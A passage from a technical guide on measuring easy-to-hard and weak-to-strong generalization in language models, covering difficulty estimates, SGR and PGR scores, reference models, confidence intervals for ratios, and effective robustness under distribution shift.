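Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the last definition on a large scale. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six public benchmarks and fitted a model from educational testing, in which a language model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

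$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If every model has answered every question, this formula ranks the questions in essentially the same order as the share of models that got each one right.

The model-based ranking had little relation to human ideas of difficulty. The hardest tenth of one benchmark included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest tenth included an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams. The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and model-based difficulty was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on competition problems from MATH. The MATH figure may be low partly because Kordi and colleagues used only problems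 at MATH's highest difficulty level, 5. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and difficulty estimated from 35 models.

If the claim is about human supervision, tasks should be split by whether people can label them, since that limits the training data. The experimenter should also check that the untrained student does worse on the hard level. If it doesn't, success there is weak evidence of transfer.

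Estimating a model's success rate on each problem also takes more answers than most experimenters collect. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, classed a problem as hard if a small model solved it at most 10% of the time. They made two independent attempts to pick out the hard problems, using 8 to 16 answers per problem. Of the problems picked in either attempt, only 63% to 73% were picked in both. They project that raising this to 90% would take 242 answers per problem.

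This kind of noise can create a false gain. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it eight times in a row. If the experimenter then puts that problem in the "never solved" group and the trained model solves it 20% of the time, training seems to have helped when nothing has changed. The experimenter can avoid this by scoring the untrained model on fresh answers after finalizing the groups.

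### The first results

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one given easy examples, one given hard examples and one given none. Their score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

It is 1 if easy examples help as much as hard ones and 0 if they don't help at all. Unlike performance gap recovered (PGR), it starts from the untrained model's score and not from a weak supervisor's. The main results are for Llama-2-70B with eight or ten solved examples in the prompt:

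| Data set | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. Only the ARC result is precise enough to support this by itself, and the interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%. The intervals are wide because examples of any kind helped only a little. On MMLU questions of all levels, examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. When the gap is only 8.5 points, a two-point error changes the ratio by almost a quarter.

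The comparison model also had few hard examples. Even when Hase and colleagues trained models instead of prompting them, they used only 160 examples, to leave enough hard questions for testing. A comparison model trained on thousands of hard examples might have had a larger advantage. They explain that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which is consistent with the small number of examples used. But recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

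Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether judging answers transfers to harder problems better than producing them. They used MATH, whose problems have five levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. An evaluator, a reward model that checks each step of a solution, learned from easy problems only. It then either chose among a generator's answers or supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. When it weighted the votes among sampled answers, it beat a simple majority vote, and by more on the hard problems. These are scores from the reinforcement learning experiments, for models with seven billion parameters:

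| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitation of solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

An overall score that combines easy and hard problems is poor evidence of transfer from easy to hard. The last model has the best overall score, with human supervision only on easy problems, but almost all of its improvement over the second model is on easy problems. On hard problems, the second model scored 14.9% and the last scored 16.0%, a difference of three problems out of about 262. When the easy-trained evaluator also scored answers to hard problems in another training procedure, iterative DPO, the hard score fell to 10.7%.

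The table also shows why Sun and colleagues avoided a gap-recovered score, which would have used the model trained to imitate solutions from all levels as the upper limit. That model scored lower on hard tasks than the one trained to imitate only solutions to easy tasks.

Their evidence from programming is better. An evaluator and a 34-billion-parameter generator were both trained on introductory problems, and the evaluator chose among 16 of the generator's programs. On interview-level problems, the chosen programs passed an average of 25.8% of tests, compared with 19.4% for the generator's single most likely program. On competition problems, they passed 10.0%, compared with 8.5%, but this was still below the 11.3% of a generator trained on all levels.

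### Reading a table of training level against test level

A single split into easy and hard gives one number, which depends on where the experimenter divides them. A table with several difficulty levels shows how far the training generalizes. In this invented example, an experimenter sorts 5,000 mathematics problems into five difficulty levels of equal size and reserves 300 problems in each for testing. Each row shows a separate copy of the same model, trained on 700 gold-labelled problems, and each entry is the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

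| Trained on | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 68 | 54 | 38 | 22 |
| Level 1 | **90** | 77 | 60 | 40 | 21 |
| Level 2 | 89 | **80** | 66 | 45 | 25 |
| Level 3 | 86 | 79 | **69** | 51 | 30 |
| Level 4 | 82 | 74 | 67 | **54** | 35 |
| Level 5 | 77 | 69 | 62 | 52 | **37** |
| 140 from each level | 88 | 79 | 67 | 52 | 34 |

The useful comparisons are within columns, where every model is tested on problems of the same level. The model trained on level 1 drops from 90% to 21% across its row, but most of that drop is due to harder problems, since even the model trained on level 5 gets only 37% on level 5 problems. On those problems, the untrained model gets 22% and the model trained on level 3 gets 30%. Training on level 3 therefore adds eight points, compared with 15 for training on level 5, which gives an SGR of 53%. The SGR is 20% for training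 on level 2 and slightly negative for level 1.

The choice of training and test levels can change the conclusion, even with the same model and the same problems. Training on level 3 and testing on level 4 gives an SGR of 81%, which might suggest that easy data is nearly as good as hard data. Training on level 1 and testing on level 5 would suggest that easy data is useless.

The lower left shows transfer from harder problems to easier ones. The model trained on level 5 scores 77% on level 1, three points worse than with no training. With 300 test problems, the standard error of a score near 30% is about 2.6 points, so confirming a difference of two or three points requires more problems or repeated runs.

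Researchers can test a supervision method by filling in the table twice, once with plain training and once with the method. If the method adds three percentage points everywhere, including the bold diagonal, it is a better way to train but doesn't improve generalization from easy labels to harder tasks. If the score for training on level 2 and testing on level 5 rose from 25% to 31% while the diagonal stayed the same, that would be evidence that the method improves this generalization.

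### Newer results

Kordi and colleagues made tables of this kind with ten levels, for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training on one level helped mainly on neighbouring levels. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on the next few levels, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the scale. When the training and test levels were far apart, some models did worse than with no training, whether the training level was the easier or the harder of the two.

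This is good evidence that transfer weakens with distance, but not that hard labels would have done much better. Kordi and colleagues did not test models on the level they were trained on, because they had no separate test questions within each level, so SGR can't be calculated. Some levels were also small, with about 117 questions in ARC and 76 in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. A score below the untrained model's may also have a cause other than the difficulty gap. When they fine-tuned on MATH's own solutions, every model got worse, and they had to replace many of the solutions with correct ones written by the models.

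The training method may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate solutions. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on artificial deduction problems, which made it possible to set the number of steps exactly and unlikely that the models had seen the answers. In one set of arithmetic problems, the models trained on one to five steps and faced up to 18:

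| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 39% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 75% | 70% | 62% | 44% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 98% | 94% | 87% |

Imitation training sometimes made models worse at the longer problems. Presenting easy problems first, the study's main subject, made no consistent difference. With easy problems first, the two Llama models scored 28% and 87% on problems of 11 to 18 steps. Mordig and colleagues did not train a model on the long problems, so we don't know how much of the possible gain these students achieved.

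*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found the same pattern in planning problems. After training on easier cases, every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on harder ones, and reinforcement learning did best. In *Chart-RL* (2026), however, reinforcement learning on easy questions about charts soon reached about 90% accuracy in training but lowered scores on two benchmarks by just over 1%, while training on hard questions raised them. A model learns little from reinforcement learning on questions it nearly always answers correctly. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained student models on feedback from a teacher model, reports that very easy or very hard mathematics problems alone generally worked less well than a varied mixture. The table should therefore include a row for mixed difficulty, as above.

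Some supervision methods depend on a component that must also transfer to harder tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the student probably knows it, the method trains on the student's own answer. Otherwise, it trains on an answer based on the weak supervisor's label. They measured the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it scores a question the student can answer higher than one the student can't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

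| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same data set | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

Lang and colleagues describe this as decent generalization across tasks and difficulties. On GSM8K, however, the classifier trained on ARC was slightly worse than guessing, so it would be no use for deciding which answers to trust. The cause may be the change of subject from science to mathematics rather than the difficulty. Training on short GSM8K problems and testing on long ones would vary the difficulty while keeping the subject the same.

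### Wrong and unbalanced labels

Hard questions tend to have more labelling errors. Splitting questions by how often models answer them correctly concentrates these errors further in the hardest group, because good models all appear to fail when the gold label is wrong. If 2% of the 5,000 problems in the invented example had wrong gold labels, and all 100 ended up in level 5, they would make up 10% of that level. Kordi and colleagues checked for such errors and found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of that group.

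Errors in the hard training labels can make easy supervision look better than it is. Suppose these errors lower the score of the model trained on level 5 from 37% to 32%. The SGR for training on level 3 then rises from 53% to 80%, although that model hasn't changed. A comparison meant to decide which data to buy should include label errors. Hase and colleagues simulated this on MMLU, with twice as many errors in the hard labels as in the easy ones, and found that easy data gave better results once the error rate in the easy labels reached about 10%. A test of how well learning transfers should instead use hard labels that are as clean as possible. Several experts can check the labels, but discarding every question on which they disagree may remove the hardest ones, so the results should include the number discarded.

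The mix of answers can also change with difficulty. Hase and colleagues could not use answer length to measure difficulty on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, because it would have put every "no" in one group and every "yes" in the other. The problem is less obvious with evaluators: if a generator solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, an evaluator that approves every solution is 80% accurate on the easy problems and 20% on the hard ones. Testing with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem makes its accuracy 50% on both.

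Balanced data is good for comparing difficulty levels, but it makes the task easier than it is in real use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard tests are too optimistic for this reason, and also because the tests lack distracting features and contain only questions with definite answers. One of the methods they tried was a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained the classifier on easy statements comparing numbers.

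- **Distracting features.** When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution cost most of them less than two.
- **Unbalanced data.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, methods that learned from those examples were poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, with an AUROC of at most 75%. The classifier trained on number statements did not use those examples. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.
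- **Questions without a definite answer.** The methods gave political value judgements scores almost as extreme as those they gave to solutions of mathematics problems.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so these failures may not carry over to them. But adding each challenge to the hard level of an easy-to-hard test takes little work, and gold labels there can reveal failures that could go unnoticed on tasks nobody can label.

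## Baselines, reference models and the scores computed from them

If a student ranks 61% of the response pairs in a new data set correctly, that could be a success or a failure, depending on how other models do on the same pairs. A test of a supervision method therefore needs at least four models besides the student that the method produces:

| Model | Training | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
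| Supervisor | Gold labels on the source data | Whether the student outperforms the model that labelled its data |
| Untrained student | None, or a few examples in the prompt | How much of the ability was there already |
| Plain student | The supervisor's labels, with standard training | Whether the method adds anything |
| Gold-label reference model | Gold labels, same size as the student | How much room there was for improvement |

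The untrained student becomes a more important baseline as models improve. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prompting worked badly for most model sizes, but on many of the seven language tasks, prompting the largest models with five gold-labelled examples did about as well as fine-tuning them. A fair version of this baseline uses examples labelled by the supervisor, since the trained student gets no gold labels either. With such prompts, the largest students matched or beat plain fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than both. An untrained language model has no reward score, so in a preference test the experimenter has to ask it which response is better or check which response it assigns a higher probability.

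If the budget allows, a fifth model is worth adding, a large model trained directly on the supervisor's gold-labelled data. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the student with such a model. In the hospital example, engineers could skip the radiologist and train the large model on the biopsied scans from machine A. If that model does better than the student on machine B, the radiologist's labels were not worth collecting.

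The reference model also needs any extra training that the student gets. In one reward-modelling experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which responses people preferred. This also helped models trained on gold labels, so the team gave the reference model the same extra step. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65%, and the reference model 70% without the extra step. The student seems to have closed half of the gap between the supervisor and the reference model, but if the extra step raises the reference model to 73%, the student has closed only 38% of the gap.

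### Which gold labels the reference model learned from

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the usual way to express this. If $A_w$, $A_m$ and $A_g$ are the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the gold-label reference model on the same test data, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_m - A_w}{A_g - A_w}.$$

Under distribution shift, the formula is incomplete unless it specifies where the reference model's gold labels came from. Comparing the student with a reference model trained on gold labels from the target distribution measures how much of that model's ability on the target distribution the supervision has elicited. If the reference model is instead trained on gold labels for the student's own training data, the comparison measures how much performance the student loses by learning from weak labels. The two reference models are the same in tests of unfamiliar labelling, such as those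 of Jeon and colleagues, but tests of unfamiliar testing, such as those of Le and colleagues, need both.

Le and colleagues use the two to split the student's shortfall on target data. Let $A_g^{T}$ be the accuracy of the reference model trained on the target distribution, and $A_g^{S}$ that of the one trained on the source distribution, which is also the student's. Both are measured on the target data:

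$$A_g^{T} - A_m = \underbrace{(A_g^{T} - A_g^{S})}_{\text{cost of the shift}} + \underbrace{(A_g^{S} - A_m)}_{\text{cost of the weak labels}}$$

For Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the target-trained reference model scored 72.64% and the source-trained one 60.98%.

| Student | Accuracy | Total shortfall | Cost of the shift | Cost of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
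| Plain training | 54.42% | 18.22 | 11.66 | 6.56 |
| ANCHOR | 61.15% | 11.49 | 11.66 | −0.17 |

The supervisor scored 52.96%, so the ANCHOR student has a PGR of 102% against the source-trained reference model and 42% against the target-trained one. The first figure means that gold labels for HelpSteer3 would not have helped this student on Anthropic Helpful. The second means that the student still performs far below what a model of the same size can achieve on that dataset.

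Across all the OOD tests, the shift lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points. Weak labels lowered them by another 1.15 points with plain training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. A method that only corrected the supervisor's mistakes could therefore have raised scores only slightly on these data sets.

Neither reference model is a true upper limit. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the target-trained reference model did worst, the "cost of the shift" is negative.

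### Gains in percentage points

Le and colleagues also define three scores that need no reference model. Write $A(S)$ for accuracy on held-out source data and $A(T)$ for accuracy on target data:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_m(S) - A_w(S)$$

$$\text{absolute OOD gain} = A_m(T) - A_w(T)$$

$$\text{net transfer score} = \text{absolute OOD gain} - \max\bigl(0,\; A_w(S) - A_m(S)\bigr)$$

The net transfer score subtracts any loss on the source data from the gain on the target data, but gives no credit for a gain on the source data. The Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 shows why one might want this:

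| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.03% | 52.96% |
| SEAM student | 58.36% | 62.91% |
| Gain | −15.67 | +9.95 |

SEAM has the largest absolute OOD gain of the four methods here, but its net transfer score is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72. ANCHOR, which gained on both data sets, scores 8.19.

The subtraction assumes that a point lost on the source data matters as much as a point gained on the target data. That is reasonable for a reward model that must handle both kinds of conversation. If developers will use the model only on conversations like those in Anthropic Helpful, the loss on HelpSteer3 doesn't matter and SEAM is the better choice. It is therefore best to publish both gains next to the net score. The supervisor's score also matters. This supervisor scored 52.96%, barely better than guessing, so beating it by ten points is less impressive than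 it sounds.

All three scores compare the student with its supervisor, so they can't separate robustness from a general improvement. A more direct measure of robustness is how much more the method adds to plain training on the target data than on the source data:

$$\text{extra gain under shift} = \bigl[A_{\text{method}}(T) - A_{\text{plain}}(T)\bigr] - \bigl[A_{\text{method}}(S) - A_{\text{plain}}(S)\bigr]$$

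For ANCHOR in the same case, this score is 6.73 − 1.86 = 4.87 points, though its average over all the data sets is about −0.2. For SEAM, the score is 8.49 + 17.38 = 25.87 points, mostly because of its very poor performance on HelpSteer3. A high score is evidence of robustness only if the method also beats plain training on the target data and loses little on the source data.

### Elicitation and calibration

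Clymer and colleagues wanted the GENIES scores to separate failures of supervision from lack of ability. A model may judge Spanish instructions badly because it has read little Spanish, which no supervision method would fix. The scores use three accuracies on the target data: $S$ for the model tuned on source data, $Z$ for the untuned model, and $T$ for a model tuned on the target task.

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

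With $S$ = 72%, $Z$ = 60% and $T$ = 90%, elicitation is 80% and differential elicitation is 13%. Elicitation is meant to measure the share of examples that the model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. With two responses to choose from, it overstates that share, since a model that guessed would score 50/90, or 56%. Differential elicitation corrects for what the untuned model could already do. Its denominator is also never close to zero, which makes it much more stable than PGR. But its maximum depends on the untuned model's score. If that score is 85%, even a perfect method gets only 6%, so a low result may just mean there was little left to gain.

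To measure $T$, Clymer and colleagues tried seven tuning methods on at most 650 examples and kept the best result, which came from LoRA for 81% of the target data sets. Tuning on the target task can teach a model new skills or let it exploit accidental cues, and either would make $T$ too high. In their sycophancy data, for instance, some prompts gave away the correct answer, so they measured $T$ on a version without those prompts.

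Their other score is calibration error, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort the predictions into $b = 5$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\bigl(\text{confidence}_i - \text{accuracy}_i\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose confidence and accuracy agree in three of five bins. In the fourth, the model is 85% confident and right 75% of the time, and in the fifth it is 95% confident and right 75% of the time. The calibration error is $\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 0.2^2)/5}$ = 0.10. Every bin counts equally, so the error would still be 0.10 if the fifth bin held 90% of the predictions. Weighting the bins by size would give about 0.19 in that case. A model that is 50% confident in every choice and right half the time has no calibration error, so the score is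 useful only alongside accuracy.

### When the gap is too small for PGR

On PKU-SafeRLHF, Le and colleagues report a PGR of about 2,700% for the Qwen student trained with ANCHOR. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 90.18% and the reference model 88.05%, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{90.18 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{2.21}{0.08} \approx 27.6.$$

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so a gap of 0.08 points is about one pair. If the reference model had ranked one more pair correctly, PGR would have been about 1,370%, and if it had ranked two fewer correctly, about −2,600%. The student's gain would have been 2.21 points in both cases. Le and colleagues point out this problem and report PGR mainly for comparison with earlier work.

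When the reference model does worse than the supervisor, the gap is negative and a worse student gets a higher PGR. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen reference model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 1.03 points below the supervisor. The ANCHOR student scored 2.61 points below the supervisor, so its PGR is (−2.61)/(−1.03), or 253%. The plain student scored only 0.04 points below the supervisor, and its PGR is 4%.

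Small gaps are common when the supervisor is decent and performance on the task is hard to improve. For example, one gap was 1.9 points on the medical questions that Jeon and colleagues used.

### Uncertainty in PGR

All three scores in the PGR formula are estimates, and the supervisor's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard errors of the three scores, their errors are independent, and $\rho$ is the PGR, a linear approximation gives

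$$\text{standard error of PGR} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + (1-\rho)^2\sigma_w^2 + \rho^2\sigma_g^2}}{|A_g - A_w|}.$$

Suppose each score has a standard error of one point. With scores of 60%, 65% and 70% for the supervisor, student and reference model, PGR is 50% with a standard error of 12 percentage points. With scores of 60%, 61% and 62%, PGR is again 50%, but its standard error is 61 percentage points.

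The second standard error can't be trusted, because the approximation fails when the true gap could be zero. In *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, Franz (2007) tested several ways of finding 95% confidence limits on simulated data. This approximation and the ordinary bootstrap worked well when the standard error of the denominator was less than a third of the denominator's value. The denominator here is the gap, which is 10 points in the first example and 2 points in the second, with a standard error of 1.4 in both, so only the first example meets this condition.

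Fieller's method, from 1940, works in both cases. For each candidate value of $\rho$, it tests whether the data are consistent with that value, without dividing by the gap:

$$t(\rho) = \frac{(A_m - A_w) - \rho\,(A_g - A_w)}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + (1-\rho)^2\sigma_w^2 + \rho^2\sigma_g^2}}$$

The 95% confidence set contains every $\rho$ for which $t$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. In the first example, it runs from 25% to 75%. In the second, it contains every number, so the experiment provides no information about PGR. For the PKU-SafeRLHF result, the set calculated from only the variation between seeds excludes only values between about −270% and 320%, because the student clearly beat its supervisor but the gap could be slightly positive or slightly negative.

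*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that people may use other methods mainly because such answers look strange. But Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

### A bootstrap over seeds and test items

The independence assumption is rarely true in practice. The student learned from the supervisor, and all the models face the same test items. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results to see how much they vary, can take account of this. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT and devised a version that resamples training runs and test items together. Adapted to weak-to-strong training, it works as follows:

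1. For each seed, train a full set of models: a supervisor, a plain student and a method student that both learn from its labels, and a reference model. Record which test items each model gets right.
2. Draw a new sample of seeds with replacement, as many as there were originally, so that some sets of models appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the test items. If the items come in groups, such as photographs from one camera, draw whole groups.
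3. Average each model's score over the drawn seeds and items, using the same draw for every model, and compute the gains and the gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval for each gain, and the standard deviation of the gap is its standard error.
5. If the measured gap is more than three times its standard error, take the middle 95% of the PGRs as well.

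If the gap is smaller than that, Franz recommends a variant by Hwang, which resamples $t(\rho)$ instead of the ratio and can therefore give unbounded intervals.

Comparing students that share a supervisor gives a more precise estimate of a method's gain. Suppose three supervisors produce plain students that score 70, 74 and 72 and method students that score 72.5, 75.5 and 74. The method gains 2.5, 1.5 and 2 points, an average of 2 with a standard error of 0.3. Ignoring which students shared a supervisor would give the same average but a standard error of 1.4, and the gain might be mistaken for noise.

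Bootstrapping cannot make up for having very few seeds. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four, which allow only 256 possible resamples, so it calls its intervals descriptive. Even if the method wins with all four seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes six wins out of six. The study's intervals also leave out the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs. Resampling only the seeds shows whether new training runs would give a similar result on the same items, but not whether the result would hold on new items.

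### When to report points instead

PGR is worth reporting when the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the reference model is positive and more than three times its standard error. Otherwise, the gains in percentage points, with their intervals, are enough. All the methods in one test share the same supervisor and reference model, so PGR ranks them exactly as their accuracies do when the gap is positive. PGR is useful only for comparing results across tests with different amounts of room for improvement.

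It is best to choose between the two before running the method. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence limits are finite, the true confidence level can be far below the stated one. The supervisor and reference model don't depend on the method, so an experimenter can train a few of each in advance and use the measured gap between them to decide whether to use PGR. Using new seeds for the final experiment keeps this decision separate from the result.

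### Averaging over several tests

A paper with many tests usually needs a summary score, and with PGR the choice of average can determine which method scores best. In Le and colleagues' tests on three harmlessness data sets, the Qwen students outscored their supervisors by 0.92 points on Anthropic Harmless, 0.08 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 2.67 on RAIL. Each gain was measured on the data set that the student trained on.

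| Method | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | Mean PGR | Median PGR | Total gain ÷ total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.48 | 0.82 | −0.51 | 389% | 161% | 49% |
| Confidence loss | 0.05 | 1.23 | −0.82 | 504% | 5% | 13% |
| SEAM | −14.71 | 3.36 | −10.28 | 739% | −385% | −589% |
| ANCHOR | 1.48 | 2.21 | 0.00 | 974% | 161% | 101% |

SEAM ranks second by mean performance gap recovered (PGR), although it lost more than ten points on two of the three data sets. The confidence loss ranks above plain training by the same measure, although its total gain is about a quarter as large. Both rankings are due entirely to the scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap that PGR divides by was one pair.

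*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* summarizes its language tasks with the median, which is much less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. But the median doesn't reflect how large the other results are. ANCHOR and plain training have the same median here, even though ANCHOR did better on two data sets and no worse on the third.

Dividing the total gain by the total gap is more sensible. The total gap is 3.67 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 from the variation between seeds, so it is large enough to divide by even though the gap for PKU-SafeRLHF is not. The total gap is the same for all four methods, so this ratio ranks them in the same order as their average gain in points, which is easier to understand. Likewise, with repeated runs of one test, it is better to average the scores over seeds and then divide once. In Franz's simulations, averaging the individual ratios gave noisier and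 often biased results, and the confidence limits became less accurate over much of the tested range as the sample grew.

A geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root, suits ratios that are always positive, such as a method's error rate divided by plain training's. If a method halves the error rate on one test and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean is 1. It is still 1 if plain training's error rate is divided by the method's instead. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 in both cases, which makes whichever method is in the numerator appear to make 25% more errors than the other.

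A geometric mean can't be used for PGR or for gains in points, because both may be zero or negative. ANCHOR's PGR of zero on RAIL would make its geometric mean zero, whatever its PGR elsewhere. Even for error rates, a geometric mean treats a rise from 1% to 2% as cancelling out a fall from 40% to 20%.

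## Ruling out other explanations for a gain

A supervision method can beat plain training on the target data by several points, with a confidence interval well above zero, without making the student more robust. The student may be better at the task in general. The method may have used more data or more supervisors than the baseline, or its developers may have tuned it on target labels. One or two extra models are usually enough to test each explanation.

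### A better model overall

On many shifts, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers. The accuracy of ordinary models on the standard test photographs almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers had built in much the same way. A higher score on the second set is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it exceeds what the model's standard accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues call this excess effective robustness:

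$$\text{effective robustness} = A(T) - \beta\bigl(A(S)\bigr)$$

Here $A(S)$ is a model's accuracy on familiar data, and $A(T)$ is its accuracy on unfamiliar data. An ordinary model that scores $x$ on familiar data usually scores $\beta(x)$ on unfamiliar data.

A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much the method changes the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar data. A method is useful only if both are positive. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, does not meet this condition. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training.

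To estimate $\beta$, one needs several plain students with different accuracies. In this invented example, five plain students learned from labels for scans from machine A:

| Plain student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on machine A | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on machine B | 57% | 61% | 68% | 72% | 80% |

The usual procedure, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out, is to convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a straight line. For these students, the line is

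$$\text{logit}\,A(T) = -0.419 + 0.813\,\text{logit}\,A(S).$$

Suppose three methods each start from plain student 3. The first method's student scores 86% on machine A, a logit of 1.815. The line gives a predicted logit of −0.419 + 0.813 × 1.815 = 1.057 on machine B, or a score of 74.2%.

| Method | Machine A | Machine B | Expected on B | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
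| First | 86% | 75% | 74.2% | +0.8 | +7 |
| Second | 81% | 74% | 68.1% | +5.9 | +6 |
| Third | 72% | 66% | 58.6% | +7.4 | −2 |

The first method has the largest gain on machine B, but nearly all of it is expected from a better student. The remaining 0.8 points are within the noise, since plain students also lie up to a point from the line. Only the second method's result is evidence of useful robustness. The third method has the highest effective robustness but does worse than plain training on both machines.

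The line also corrects a weakness in the "extra gain under shift" from the previous section, which is calculated as if a general improvement raised accuracy equally on both machines. If a plain student improves from 80% to 90% on machine A and stays on the line, its accuracy on machine B rises from 67.0% to 79.7%. Its extra gain would be 2.7 points, though it is no more robust than before.

### Where the line breaks

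In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many shifts, transformed OOD accuracy was close to a linear function of transformed in-distribution accuracy. On FMoW's satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy. Different hyperparameters, shorter training and more data from the same distribution all moved models along the line, so they are convenient ways to produce the plain students.

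But under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy don't fall along a single line. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. On the iWildCam photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on captioned web images lost much of their apparent effective robustness when the comparison accounted for several ID test sets instead of ImageNet alone. The plain students should therefore start from the same pretrained model as the method's student.

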